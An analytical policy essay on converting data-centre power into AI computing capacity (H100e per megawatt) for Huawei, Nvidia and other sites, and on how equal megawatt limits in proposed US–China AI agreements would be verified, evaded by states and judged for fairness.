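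Epoch AI has already had to correct an error of this kind. On 6 November, according to its change log, *AI data centers updates*, it revised its estimates for another Huawei site, in Wuhu. The estimated power barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts, but the estimated computing capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e. Epoch AI had assumed the site held about 101,000 910Cs, and now assumes a mixture of 23,000 910Cs, 33,000 910Bs, 33,000 950PRs and 84,000 of Nvidia's H20s. By ChinaTalk's conversion, each H20 counts for 0.15 H100e, so the H20s would use about half of the site's power and provide less than a quarter of its computing. Six days after the revision, Cottier and Bye still named Wuhu as one of only two reviewed Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which fits the old estimate better than the new one.

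Knowing the country therefore isn't enough to choose a factor. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts for a site that uses several generations of Google's own TPU chips. The table compares this site with others from the change log.

| Site | Main chips | IT power, MW | H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Wuhu, China | H20, several Ascends | 197 | 53,000 | 269 |
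| Envision Galaxy Ulanqab, China | – | 118 | 48,000 | 407 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | Ascend 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |
| Amazon New Carlisle, US | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Google Omaha, US | Google TPUs | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Colossus 2, US | Nvidia GB200, GB300 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Anthropic Lake Mariner, US | Google TPU v7 | 210 | 293,000 | 1,395 |

Within each country, the highest factor here is about 1.8 times the lowest. So even an analyst who has the right country can make a larger error by assuming the wrong chips than by misjudging the power by a factor of 1.4.

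### The planned Ascend 950DT building

The hardware question will come up again at Horinger itself. Building 6, now under construction, can reportedly hold 100,000 AI accelerators and will use Ascend 950 chips. Given the date, Epoch AI assumes the 950DT and applies the 76 percent occupancy rate, which leaves about 75,600 chips. They would add 135 megawatts and 37,000 H100e:

37,000 H100e ÷ 135 MW = 274 H100e per megawatt

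The 950DT does less 8-bit arithmetic per watt than the 910C, so the new building would provide little more than half as many H100e per megawatt as the existing buildings. Applying the existing buildings' figure of 476 H100e per megawatt to the new building would give 64,000 H100e, which is 74 percent too high. The new building would increase the campus's power by 63 percent, from 216 to 351 megawatts, but its computing capacity by only 36 percent, to 141,000 H100e.

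Epoch AI's estimate of 135 megawatts implies about 1,790 watts per chip, while Huawei's rating for the Atlas 950 cabinet works out to about 1,560 watts per chip. At Huawei's rating, the building would need 118 megawatts and its factor would be about 314. The factors from the two power estimates fall on either side of the 297 calculated earlier from the cabinet's own specifications. The February 2028 opening date is an extrapolation from how long earlier buildings took, and Huawei could fill the building with a newer chip by then.

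### How analysts find out which chips a site uses

Sales records give the broadest coverage, because they narrow down which chips any operator could have bought by a given date. They work best where one company both makes the chips and runs the building. Even then, the result depends on the assumed delay between sale and use. Cottier and Bye assume four months for Horinger, while Epoch AI assumes three in its general method. The difference hardly matters for Building 2, since Huawei had long been selling the 910C, but it could change the result for a building that opens just after a new chip goes on sale.

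The main weakness is that sales records miss smuggled chips. Huawei has little reason to use Nvidia's chips in its own showcase data centre, but other Chinese operators have reason to. If smuggled chips of the type used at Colossus 2 drew a tenth of the power at a site otherwise identical to Horinger, the site's computing capacity would be about 93,000 H100e, 15 percent more than an estimate based on sales records.

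Project documents and official statements can sometimes fill this gap. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes plans that openly included chips the operators could not legally import, including 80,500 for a single site. All 115,000 chips would draw about 167 megawatts, nearly the same as Horinger's running buildings, and provide 42 percent more computing. However, the operators may never obtain the chips they plan to buy.

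Official performance figures can also be ambiguous about numerical precision. The same article relays a claim that a data centre in Xinjiang provides 24,000 petaFLOP/s, supposedly equivalent to around 12,000 H100s. That implies 2 petaFLOP/s per chip, the H100's 8-bit rate without sparsity. If the officials meant 16-bit arithmetic, the site would have the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s.

Sometimes the operator reveals only that the chips are domestic. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* warns that the site's one-gigawatt capacity makes it look closer to American sites than it is. If the whole gigawatt were IT power, 910Cs would provide about 476,000 H100e at Horinger's factor, while chips as inefficient as the assumed average for China's smaller makers would provide about 230,000. Knowing that the chips are Chinese rules out the 1.2 million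 H100e of a Colossus-type site, but the higher of the two remaining estimates is still more than twice the lower.

A building's cooling and floor space can rule out some hardware. Horinger's North zone has too little cooling for large numbers of AI servers. Where cooling is plentiful, floor space can help distinguish Huawei's CloudMatrix, whose racks draw about 35 kilowatts each, from Nvidia's GB200, whose racks draw 145. Building 4's 45 megawatts could power about 1,300 CloudMatrix racks or 310 GB200 racks. A 45-megawatt building too small for 1,300 racks could not use all its power on CloudMatrix. A larger building could hold either system, since an operator with GB200 racks can leave much of the floor empty.

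An inspector inside the building could determine its computing capacity by reading the labels on the servers and counting them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of where chips are, and five include monitoring of power consumption. A registry would show which chips are in the building without a visit, if every chip were registered.

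### Capacity, actual draw and use

Epoch AI estimates that the installed servers could draw at most 170 megawatts. It puts average consumption at 60 to 80 percent of capacity for the AI data centres it covers, because of idle time and maintenance. At Horinger this would mean an average IT load of 102 to 136 megawatts. Multiplying that load by 476 would give 49,000 to 65,000 H100e, an underestimate of 20 to 40 percent.

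A meter at the substation would also include the power used for cooling. With a PUE of 1.4, the average reading would be roughly 143 to 190 megawatts. This happens to be close to the 170 megawatts of IT capacity, so an analyst who ignored both idle time and cooling could still estimate capacity almost correctly. Peak readings over several months would indicate capacity better than an average, because at some point the operator will probably run most of the servers at once.

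Neither kind of reading shows what the chips are doing. At 30 percent utilisation in BF16, Horinger's three buildings could perform about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If Huawei used them all for a single training run, that would be almost 19 times the computing Meituan needed for LongCat 2.0. The chips could instead use the same electricity to answer users' questions. Huawei's documents describe the servers as suitable for both, and the campus probably has many customers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that operators can divide a site between users or run many jobs side by side.

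Thermal images also cannot show what kind of computing a data centre does, because an AI cluster and a bitcoin mine of equal power give off the same heat. SatVu (2025), a company that photographs heat from orbit, published an image of a bitcoin mining company's large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, that shows the activity of its cooling systems and substations at a resolution of 3.5 metres. Such an image could show whether Horinger's Building 2 has started up, which ordinary photographs can indicate only through vapour and fan blades.

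Electricity records also make it hard to tell computing sites from other facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the signature of a computing site as a high load that hardly varies between day and night, but Bitcoin mines and some factories and refrigerated warehouses have the same pattern. The US government has identified 137 Bitcoin mines with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts. Very frequent readings might help identify a large training run, because its chips pause together to exchange results and their power use dips each time. An operator could hide those dips with batteries, which Colossus 2 already has on site.

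### What fits below a 10-megawatt detection floor

Estimating capacity this way requires finding the site first. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that satellites reliably detect AI data centres above about 10 megawatts because of their cooling equipment. Large cooling towers only make economic sense above 5 to 10 megawatts, and a 10-megawatt AI facility needs a building of just 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one with an array of them stands out. Satellites may miss smaller data centres because a 1-megawatt site can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and hotels, and a 100-kilowatt site fits into a shipping container.

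The 10-megawatt detection threshold comes from a single test of an image classifier by Joshua Clymer. The classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). The sample evidently included nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real threshold could be anywhere in that range. It could also be lower for an intelligence agency with better images. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on one analysis and sets no lower limit on what others can detect. They also assume that the owner does not try to hide the site. If the owner does, they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

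The equivalence of 10 megawatts to about 10,000 H100e allows one kilowatt for each H100. An H100 server needs 1,454 watts per chip, so 10 megawatts of IT power supports about 6,900 H100s. The equivalence can be further off for other hardware, because what a satellite can see depends on heat, not computing capacity. The table recalculates the floor with the factors for each kind of hardware. For Nvidia's Vera Rubin, it uses Supermicro's figure of about 313 kilowatts per rack, which includes the surrounding equipment.

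| Hardware | H100e per megawatt | H100e in 10 MW | IT power for 10,000 H100e, MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 130 | 1,300 | 77 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | 297 | 3,000 | 34 |
| Horinger's present chips | 476 | 4,800 | 21 |
| Nvidia H100 | 688 | 6,900 | 15 |
| Colossus 2's chips | 1,175 | 11,800 | 8.5 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 1,940 | 19,400 | 5.2 |

If the 10 megawatts covers the whole building, every figure in the third column falls by the same proportion, so the ratios between the rows don't change. A state with Colossus-type chips can fit 2.5 times as much computing below the 10-megawatt floor as one with Horinger's, and a state with Rubin can fit 6.5 times as much as one with the Atlas 950. A state could hide a cluster of 10,000 H100e using either of the two most efficient systems. With Huawei's chips, the cluster would need 21 to 34 megawatts, enough to show up clearly in Clymer's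 test.

This could decide whether inspectors can enforce a given limit on computing. *A Narrow Path*, one of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, sets a strict ceiling of 10^19 operations per second. Counted at 8 bits, this is about 5,050 H100e. Reaching the ceiling would take 4.3 megawatts of Colossus-type hardware, well below the floor, or 10.6 megawatts of Horinger's, just above it. At 16 bits, it would take 8.6 or 21 megawatts, still on opposite sides of the floor.

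A state could also divide a larger amount of computing among several small sites. To match Horinger's 81,000 H100e without exceeding 10 megawatts at any site, it would need about 28 sites with the Atlas 950, 17 with Horinger's present chips, 7 with Colossus-type chips or 5 with Rubin. Each site needs its own staff, grid connection and deliveries, and more sites give informants and inspectors more chances to find one.

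## What an equal megawatt limit would allow each state

If an international agreement on AI allowed every state 100 megawatts, a state using the chips at Colossus 2 would have 2.5 times the computing capacity of a state using the chips at Horinger. An agreement could instead limit the operations used to train a model, the combined speed of a state's chips or the number of chips. Most published proposals limit training operations, and use power readings to find data centres or check what their chips are doing. Few limit power itself, and the clearest recent proposal to do so is a blog post.

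### What the proposed agreements count

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, finds that most would regulate models trained with more than a certain number of operations. Some laws already contain such thresholds, but the proposed ones are generally lower.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and put runs above 10^22 under international monitoring. Outsiders cannot count operations directly, so the treaty also covers hardware. States would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100e in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, at about 290 and 180 H100e,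 both far exceed that threshold. Sixteen H100s need only about 23 kilowatts of IT power, too little to stand out on a substation meter.

The same threshold includes a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the capacity of 16 H100s, so a state must declare a cluster of 14 H20s. Without the memory limit, it could leave a cluster of 106 H20s undeclared, because each counts as only 0.15 H100e.

Under this treaty, power readings would supplement inspectors and cameras in declared facilities. Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as very useful for checking another state's clusters of 10,000 H100e or more, but give it no role for clusters of 1,000 or fewer. Large data centres need transmission lines that satellites can see, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to make sure none hides AI chips.

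Papers on verification mostly do not specify the limit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use a cap on training operations as their example. They prefer tracking chips to tracking data centres, partly because many small sites may be able to train one model together. They also doubt that power readings can reveal what chips are doing if a state tries to disguise it.

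*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors use power meters to estimate a site's total computing, then check that the jobs its operator declared add up to that total. Inspectors would need a factor for converting power into computing and an estimate of utilisation, and the paper lists modelling both as an open research problem.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four set numerical limits, none in megawatts. The four are the treaty by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path*, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), and a 2025 paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues on a global regime for computing.

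| Proposal | Highest training run allowed, operations | Limit on hardware | Role of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Clusters above 16 H100e must be declared | Finding sites, checking chip use |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^19 operations per second | Finding sites |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^20 operations per second | – |
| Scher and Thiergart | Left open | Left open | Finding sites |
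| Baker and colleagues | Left open | Left open | Checking declared computing |

Continuations' blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, written before Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September 2026, proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of additional data centres they build. It calls such a deal "coarse but verifiable". States would declare their gigawatt-scale sites, account for chips and memory, and admit inspectors, much as they do for nuclear material. Other countries could join and might receive permission to build more.

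A limit on additional data centres would still let operators refit existing ones. China's H20s draw roughly 1,700 megawatts of IT power. Replacing them all with 910Cs at Horinger's conversion factor would take more than a million chips but add about 600,000 H100e without new buildings. That is a third of the computing capacity inside China at the end of 2025.

Proposals for US law don't cap power either. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends rules on how companies allocate their computing, and suggests letting them automate AI research only with models at least nine months old. A Senate bill, S.5054, uses megawatts only to decide which data centres must disclose information. Its threshold is 25 megawatts of power demand, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

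A megawatt limit would also allow more computing with each more efficient generation of chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that a new organisation set conditions for relaxing a cap on training operations, but a megawatt limit would loosen whether or not states had met any such conditions.

### A hundred megawatts each

Suppose an agreement allows each state 100 megawatts of IT power for AI. One state fills its quota with 910C hardware like Horinger's, which provides 476 H100 equivalents (H100e) per megawatt. The other uses Nvidia Blackwell systems like those at Colossus 2, which provide about 1,200 H100e per megawatt.

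910C state: 100 × 476 = 47,600 H100e

Blackwell state: 100 × 1,200 = 120,000 H100e

Each H100e performs up to 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. At 35 percent utilisation, a training run of 10^27 operations, the most that Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* would allow, takes

910C state: 10^27 ÷ (47,600 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.35) = 3.03 × 10^7 seconds, or 351 days

Blackwell state: 10^27 ÷ (120,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.35) = 1.20 × 10^7 seconds, or 139 days

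The table also includes a state that uses Huawei's newer 950DT chips, which would provide 274 H100e per megawatt, based on Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger's planned building.

| | 950DT state | 910C state | Blackwell state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity from 100 MW, H100e | 27,400 | 47,600 | 120,000 |
| Days to perform 10^27 operations | 610 | 351 | 139 |
| Power needed for 120,000 H100e, MW | 438 | 252 | 100 |
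| Power needed for 47,600 H100e, MW | 174 | 100 | 40 |

The 351-day estimate is optimistic for the 910C state because its chips don't support FP8. If it trains in BF16, the run takes 702 days, five times as long as the Blackwell state's run in FP8. The 950DT supports FP8, so the 950DT state would finish this kind of training before the 910C state, despite having 42 percent fewer H100e.

Assuming equal utilisation also favours the 950DT state. In Cunningham's model of a long training run, the 950DT ran at about 12 percent of its peak and Nvidia's GB300 at about 22 percent, including interruptions. At those rates, the 950DT state would need about 1,780 days and the Blackwell state about 220.

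All of these states could easily train smaller models. A run of 10^24 operations, the point at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, would take the 910C state 8.4 hours and the Blackwell state 3.3 hours. A megawatt limit restricts how fast a state can compute, but the state can still complete a run of any size given enough time.

The gap in computing capacity also depends on where inspectors put the meter. If the 100 megawatts include cooling, a state using 910Cs at a peak PUE of 1.4 has about 71 megawatts of IT power, enough for 34,000 H100e. A state using Blackwell chips at a peak PUE of 1.2 has about 83 megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100e, or 2.9 times as much computing capacity. A meter on the grid connection could also miss power generated on site, such as that from Colossus 2's gas turbines. Koopmanschap and Barten note that off-grid generation can hide a load from utility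 records.

### Getting more computing from the same quota

A megawatt limit changes a state's behaviour only if the state would otherwise use more power. At the end of 2025, the AI chips in China would have drawn about 5 gigawatts at full load, and chips were in shorter supply there than electricity. A limit well above 5 gigawatts would therefore have made little difference to China at first.

Under a tighter quota, a state that wants more computing has to raise its computing per megawatt. It can do this by using better chips or by running more of the same chips at a lower voltage and speed. The second method requires spare chips, so a state that is short of them can hardly use it.

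Smuggled chips would be another way to increase computing. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies, argues that a lack of computing holds them back and that loopholes in US export controls have helped them keep up. Suppose the 910C state replaces 10 megawatts of its chips with about 4,700 smuggled Blackwells:

90 × 476 + 10 × 1,200 = 54,840 H100e

The swap raises the state's computing capacity by about 7,200 H100e, or 15 percent. Without a limit, the state could have gained the same capacity by adding about 9,500 domestic 910Cs and 15 megawatts. The limit rules that out, which makes smuggling more valuable compared with domestic production. However, each smuggled chip adds less capacity than it would without a limit, because it replaces domestic chips instead of adding to them. Total smuggling could therefore rise or fall, depending on how easily the state could otherwise have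 made and powered more of its own chips. The state uses 100 megawatts before and after the swap, so it would be breaking US export rules but not the agreement.

Renting chips abroad could add more computing capacity, since those chips use the host country's power. A deal the size of Tencent's in Japan, at about 37,500 H100e, would raise the 910C state's capacity by 79 percent without using its own quota. The Continuations proposal could make such deals easier by letting other countries build more data centres. Negotiators could instead count the power against the quota of the state whose companies use the chips, but inspectors would then need customer records as well as meter readings.

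### The chip exporter's influence

The United States decides which Nvidia chips China may buy, so it would also influence how much computing China could get from a megawatt quota.

| Chips filling the quota | H100e from 100 MW | Share of the Blackwell state's computing |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 13,000 | 11% |
| Huawei 950DT | 27,400 | 23% |
| Huawei 910C | 47,600 | 40% |
| Nvidia H200 | 68,800 | 57% |
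| Nvidia Blackwell | 120,000 | 100% |

In a letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) proposed selling China only chips marginally better than Chinese ones and capping China's total computing power at 10 percent of the American total. If both countries had equal megawatt quotas and the United States filled its own with Blackwells, that cap would allow China 120 H100e per megawatt, slightly less than the H20 provides.

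The United States could not push China that low just by withholding Nvidia's chips, because China could fill its quota with domestic chips. But US controls also affect China's domestic chips. Huawei probably gave the 950 smaller dies because it could no longer count on TSMC, and 100 megawatts of 950DTs provide 20,200 fewer H100e than 100 megawatts of 910Cs.

Washington could also offer chip sales as an inducement. When it approved sales of high-end chips to China in December 2025, FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) cited reports that China would restrict some of the chips and exclude them from its subsidies. A binding megawatt limit would give Beijing a stronger reason to accept the chips, since replacing 910Cs with H200s would raise its computing capacity by 45 percent within the same quota. Washington could later stop the sales, but the installed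 chips would keep working, so it would mostly have influence over future purchases.

This would make it hard to negotiate a megawatt limit separately from export controls, as recent talks would have required. US officials kept the controls out of their September 2026 talks with China, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed later that month on a dialogue about advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

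Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the industry slow down while Washington stopped selling powerful chips to China and cracked down on smuggling and remote access. Beijing called this a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). If those restrictions accompanied a megawatt limit, China would get little more computing capacity from its quota than its domestic chips could provide. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that Amodei has conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries may be out of reach.

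### Limits in other units

Negotiators could instead limit operations per second or the number of chips, or give each type of hardware a different weight per megawatt. The table shows the computing capacity each state could have under four rules, with the IT power it would use in brackets. The weighted rule counts a megawatt of Blackwells as one unit and a megawatt of less efficient hardware as a fraction of a unit.

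| Limit per state | 950DT state, H100e | 910C state, H100e | Blackwell state, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 27,400 (100 MW) | 47,600 (100 MW) | 120,000 (100 MW) |
| 10^20 operations per second, at 8 bits | 50,500 (184 MW) | 50,500 (106 MW) | 50,500 (42 MW) |
| 50,000 chips | 24,500 (89 MW) | 38,000 (80 MW) | 126,000 (105 MW) |
| 100 weighted MW | 120,000 (438 MW) | 120,000 (252 MW) | 120,000 (100 MW) |

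Real states own several kinds of chip. For example, a state might have about 50,100 910Cs using 80 megawatts and about 9,500 Blackwells using 20 megawatts. Its total capacity would be 62,100 H100e, and it would be exactly at the plain limit of 100 megawatts.

Aguirre's ceiling of 10^20 operations per second, applied here to a whole state, would allow every state the same peak computing. The United States wrote a similar quota into its AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced. The rule would have limited many countries to importing chips with a combined 790 million points of total processing performance from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025).

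Inspectors would need to know how many chips of each type a state has, and each type's peak rate at an agreed precision. The register in the treaty by Scher and colleagues would supply the counts, because states would have to list the location, type and quantity of their chips and update the list at least every 90 days. The choice of precision can greatly affect a chip's score. If the 8-bit rate of Nvidia's GB300 matches the GB200's, the GB300 scores at least a third more points at 4 bits than at 8 bits.

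A state with fast chips has the most to gain from hiding some of them, because an undeclared Blackwell adds 2.5 H100e and an undeclared 910C adds only 0.76. Power readings would help expose extra chips. If a state declares 106 megawatts of 910Cs and draws 150, it probably has more hardware than it admits. But if it secretly fills the 106 megawatts with Blackwells, it gets 127,000 H100e and its power draw looks normal. Inspectors can assess a mixed stock by adding up the rates. The state in the example would be 11,500 H100e over the limit and would have to switch off about 24 megawatts of 910Cs.

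Limiting the number of chips requires the least technical knowledge but gives the most unequal result. With 50,000 chips each, the Blackwell state has 3.3 times the computing capacity of the 910C state and 5.1 times that of the 950DT state. Inspectors need only a count and a definition of a chip, but manufacturers could exploit the definition. The 910C and the Blackwell each contain two logic dies, and if a package counts as one chip regardless of its contents, manufacturers have a reason to put in more dies.

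The starting count would be uncertain too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a particular company. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China, at least twice the quota in this example. A state gains most by leaving its fastest chips off the list. It also has a reason to scrap its slowest chips, since an H20 takes up as much of the quota as a Blackwell. If the mixed state, which is 9,600 chips over the limit, removed that many 910Cs, it would keep 54,800 of its 62,100 H100e.

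Scher and colleagues would also let their treaty's governing body cap the annual production of AI chips. This would slow the growth of each state's stock, but a cap on only the number of chips would still favour states that make faster ones.

**Weighted megawatts.** A weighted limit multiplies the power of each type of hardware by its conversion factor relative to a reference system, here the Blackwell systems at 1,200 H100e per megawatt:

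weighted megawatts = power of type A × (factor of A ÷ 1,200) + power of type B × (factor of B ÷ 1,200) + …

A megawatt of 910Cs counts as 0.40, a megawatt of 950DTs as 0.23 and a megawatt of H20s as 0.11. If the weights are right, this is the same as a limit on operations per second, except that inspectors need to know the power of each hall and the type of hardware in it, but not the exact number of chips.

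A weighted megawatt limit gives a state a reason to lie about its hardware, whereas a plain one does not. A state that declares 910Cs may draw 252 megawatts. If it secretly uses that power to run Blackwells instead, it has 302,000 H100e, two and a half times what the agreement allows. Even replacing a tenth of the declared 910Cs would add 15 percent to its computing capacity. The states with the most to gain are those that can plausibly declare inefficient domestic chips while secretly obtaining better ones, so inspectors would have to look inside the servers.

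Mixed stocks also require more metering. The state in the example uses 80 × 0.40 + 20 × 1, or about 52 weighted megawatts. A single meter for the whole site would show 100 megawatts, and if inspectors assumed all the hardware was 910Cs, they would count only 40 weighted megawatts. They would need a separate meter for each chip type or a reliable inventory. Running chips below their rated power would also distort the result, because they would do more computing per megawatt than their weights assume.

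States would probably disagree about the weights. A megawatt of H20s counts as 0.11 megawatts of Blackwells by peak arithmetic, but about 0.87 by memory bandwidth. A state that uses H20s to generate text would want the arithmetic weight, which counts them an eighth as much toward the limit. Every state would also have a reason to understate its own chips' performance. Inspectors could test a sample of each chip type under a standard workload and repeat the test for every new generation. In the treaty by Scher and colleagues, a technical body adjusts the thresholds, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions. If the same body set the weights, either country could block one it disliked.

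## Whether an equal megawatt limit is fair

A state that fills a 100-megawatt quota with Huawei's 910C gets about 40 percent of the computing capacity that another state gets from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Its government could reasonably call an equal limit unfair, and its argument would go like this:

- An agreement should limit its parties equally in whatever creates the risk.
- Computing creates the risk, and electricity does not.
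- Equal megawatts give the parties unequal computing.
- An equal megawatt limit is therefore unfair.

### What an agreement should equalise

An equal limit per state ignores population. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so an equal limit per person would give it about four times the power. If China used 910Cs and the United States used Blackwells, China would then have about 1.6 times the computing capacity. Which rule is fairer depends on the purpose of the limit. If negotiators fear that someone will train a single dangerous model, population hardly matters, because the model is equally dangerous whichever state builds it. But the same chips also run models for ordinary users, and a larger population needs more chips for that.

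Computing is only partly responsible for the risk, because a capable model also needs data and good algorithms, the methods developers use to design and train it. Most treaty proposals regulate the computing used for training because more of it has tended to produce more capable models. As *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes, some researchers object that this is an observed pattern, not a scientific law, and want thresholds that combine several measures.

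A CSIS essay argues that China needs only enough computing in one place for one laboratory to match the leading American training runs, even if the United States has more overall. If so, a state's total computing matters less than whether it has enough to train a dangerous model. Under an equal megawatt limit, the 910C state could still complete the same training runs as the Blackwell state, but more slowly. Speed still matters because a developer who finishes sooner can start the next model sooner.

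An equal megawatt limit uses electricity as a proxy for computing, which can be fair if the proxy's errors affect all parties equally. But at least for training, the state with less efficient chips always gets less computing from its quota.

### Whether equal computing means equal capability

Two states can get different results from the same chips. Suppose the 910C state's developers need only 40 percent as much computing as their rivals to reach a given capability. An equal megawatt limit would then produce roughly equal capability, but an equal limit on computing would give the 910C state the equivalent of 2.5 times its rivals' computing.

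China probably doesn't have an advantage that large. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in algorithms and everything else AI needs except computing. If the two countries are equal in algorithms, the complaint about chips stands. A large lead would also be hard to keep, because developers publish many of their methods, which both sides can then use.

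*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines whether a shortage of computing would also slow the development of algorithms. It calculates what share of a catalogue of past innovations needed less computing than a given cap would allow. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that rival states probably already have enough hardware to keep making it. Caps might slow progress if they were set at a tenth to a hundredth of the computing that frontier models used in 2025. The calculation may overstate the effect of a cap, since researchers could find ways to use less computing or run their hardware for longer. A state with inefficient chips can therefore partly compensate with better methods, as CSIS expects China to try to do.

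Negotiators could hardly adjust quotas for differences in algorithms. Inspectors cannot measure a laboratory's secret methods, and giving less computing to better researchers would penalise them for their skill. Scher and colleagues address algorithms separately in their draft treaty, which restricts research that would advance AI toward superintelligence. They expect better algorithms and data to make future models trained with 10^24 operations more capable than today's models trained with the same amount of computing. Computing is only one of the things that determine capability, but it is the one negotiators can most easily divide equally.

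### Equal computing or no agreement as the baseline

China would have less computing than the United States under an equal megawatt limit, but it could be even further behind without one. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the current ratio of American to Chinese computing at between 9 and 12 to 1. A limit low enough to bind both countries would reduce that ratio to about 2.5 to 1 if China used 910Cs, or 3.3 to 1 if its chips matched their average efficiency at the end of 2025. The United States would give up most of its lead, so American negotiators might call the limit unfair.

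The gap could grow again after the agreement is signed. According to Scher and Thiergart, chip performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If the Blackwell state replaced its chips at that pace and the 910C state could not improve its own, the ratio would grow from 2.5 to about 4 after one year and 10 after three. Huawei will improve its chips too, but Nvidia's Vera Rubin already supplies 6.5 times as many H100e per megawatt as Huawei's Atlas 950. Even if China found the limit tolerable at first, it might soon find it much less so.

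### Who is responsible for the inefficient chips

The complaint is stronger if the other party caused the inefficiency. McGuire blames China's weaker chips largely on US and allied controls on chipmaking machines, and writes that the controls on the chips themselves aim to "maximize the United States' AI advantage over China". An equal megawatt limit would write the resulting disadvantage into a treaty, because China could no longer make up for weaker chips by running more of them.

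This argument covers the whole gap if China had a fair claim to buy Nvidia's best chips, because without US controls, Chinese data centres could have used Blackwells. It covers less of the gap if China was entitled only to make its own chips without interference, because much of Blackwell's advantage comes from its design rather than from newer manufacturing.

Defenders of the controls would say that a state may refuse to sell advanced products to a military rival and owes it no compensation. That may justify the refusal, but it doesn't show that the rival should also accept a joint limit that makes the refusal more harmful to it.

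Part of the inefficiency is also Beijing's choice. The United States has allowed licensed sales of the H200 since January 2026, while China has restricted imports and reserved state-funded data centres for domestic chips. Comparing the H200 with the other chips, in H100e per megawatt, gives a rough division of responsibility:

gap due to US controls: 1,200 ÷ 688 = 1.74

gap due to Beijing's choices: 688 ÷ 476 = 1.45

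These factors multiply to give the 2.5-fold gap between Blackwells and 910Cs. On this reasoning, an agreement might compensate China for the factor of 1.74 but not the factor of 1.45.

This division probably assigns too much of the gap to Beijing. It includes 910Cs that Chinese companies installed before they could legally buy the H200, and it assumes they could have bought as many H200s as they wanted. AI Frontiers estimates that the US cap on sales could still allow up to 2 million chips, which would have more computing capacity than all the AI chips in China at the end of 2025. The cap therefore matters less than whether supply would continue, and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping.

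Chinese officials could reply that self-reliance is a response to the controls. The US halted H20 exports to China for three months in 2025, which gave China good reason to prefer less efficient chips that no foreign state can withhold. This reply is persuasive but incomplete, because China made domestic chips a goal in its *Made in China 2025* plan of 2015, seven years before the first US controls on AI chips. It would probably have favoured domestic chips to some extent anyway.

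McGuire has another explanation, that China almost certainly refused to import H20s as a tactic to obtain better chips. This fits later events less well, because almost a year after Washington agreed to H200 sales, Beijing was still withholding approval for large-scale imports. It may have been holding out for Blackwells, but a lasting preference for domestic chips seems more likely.

### What the two governments have said

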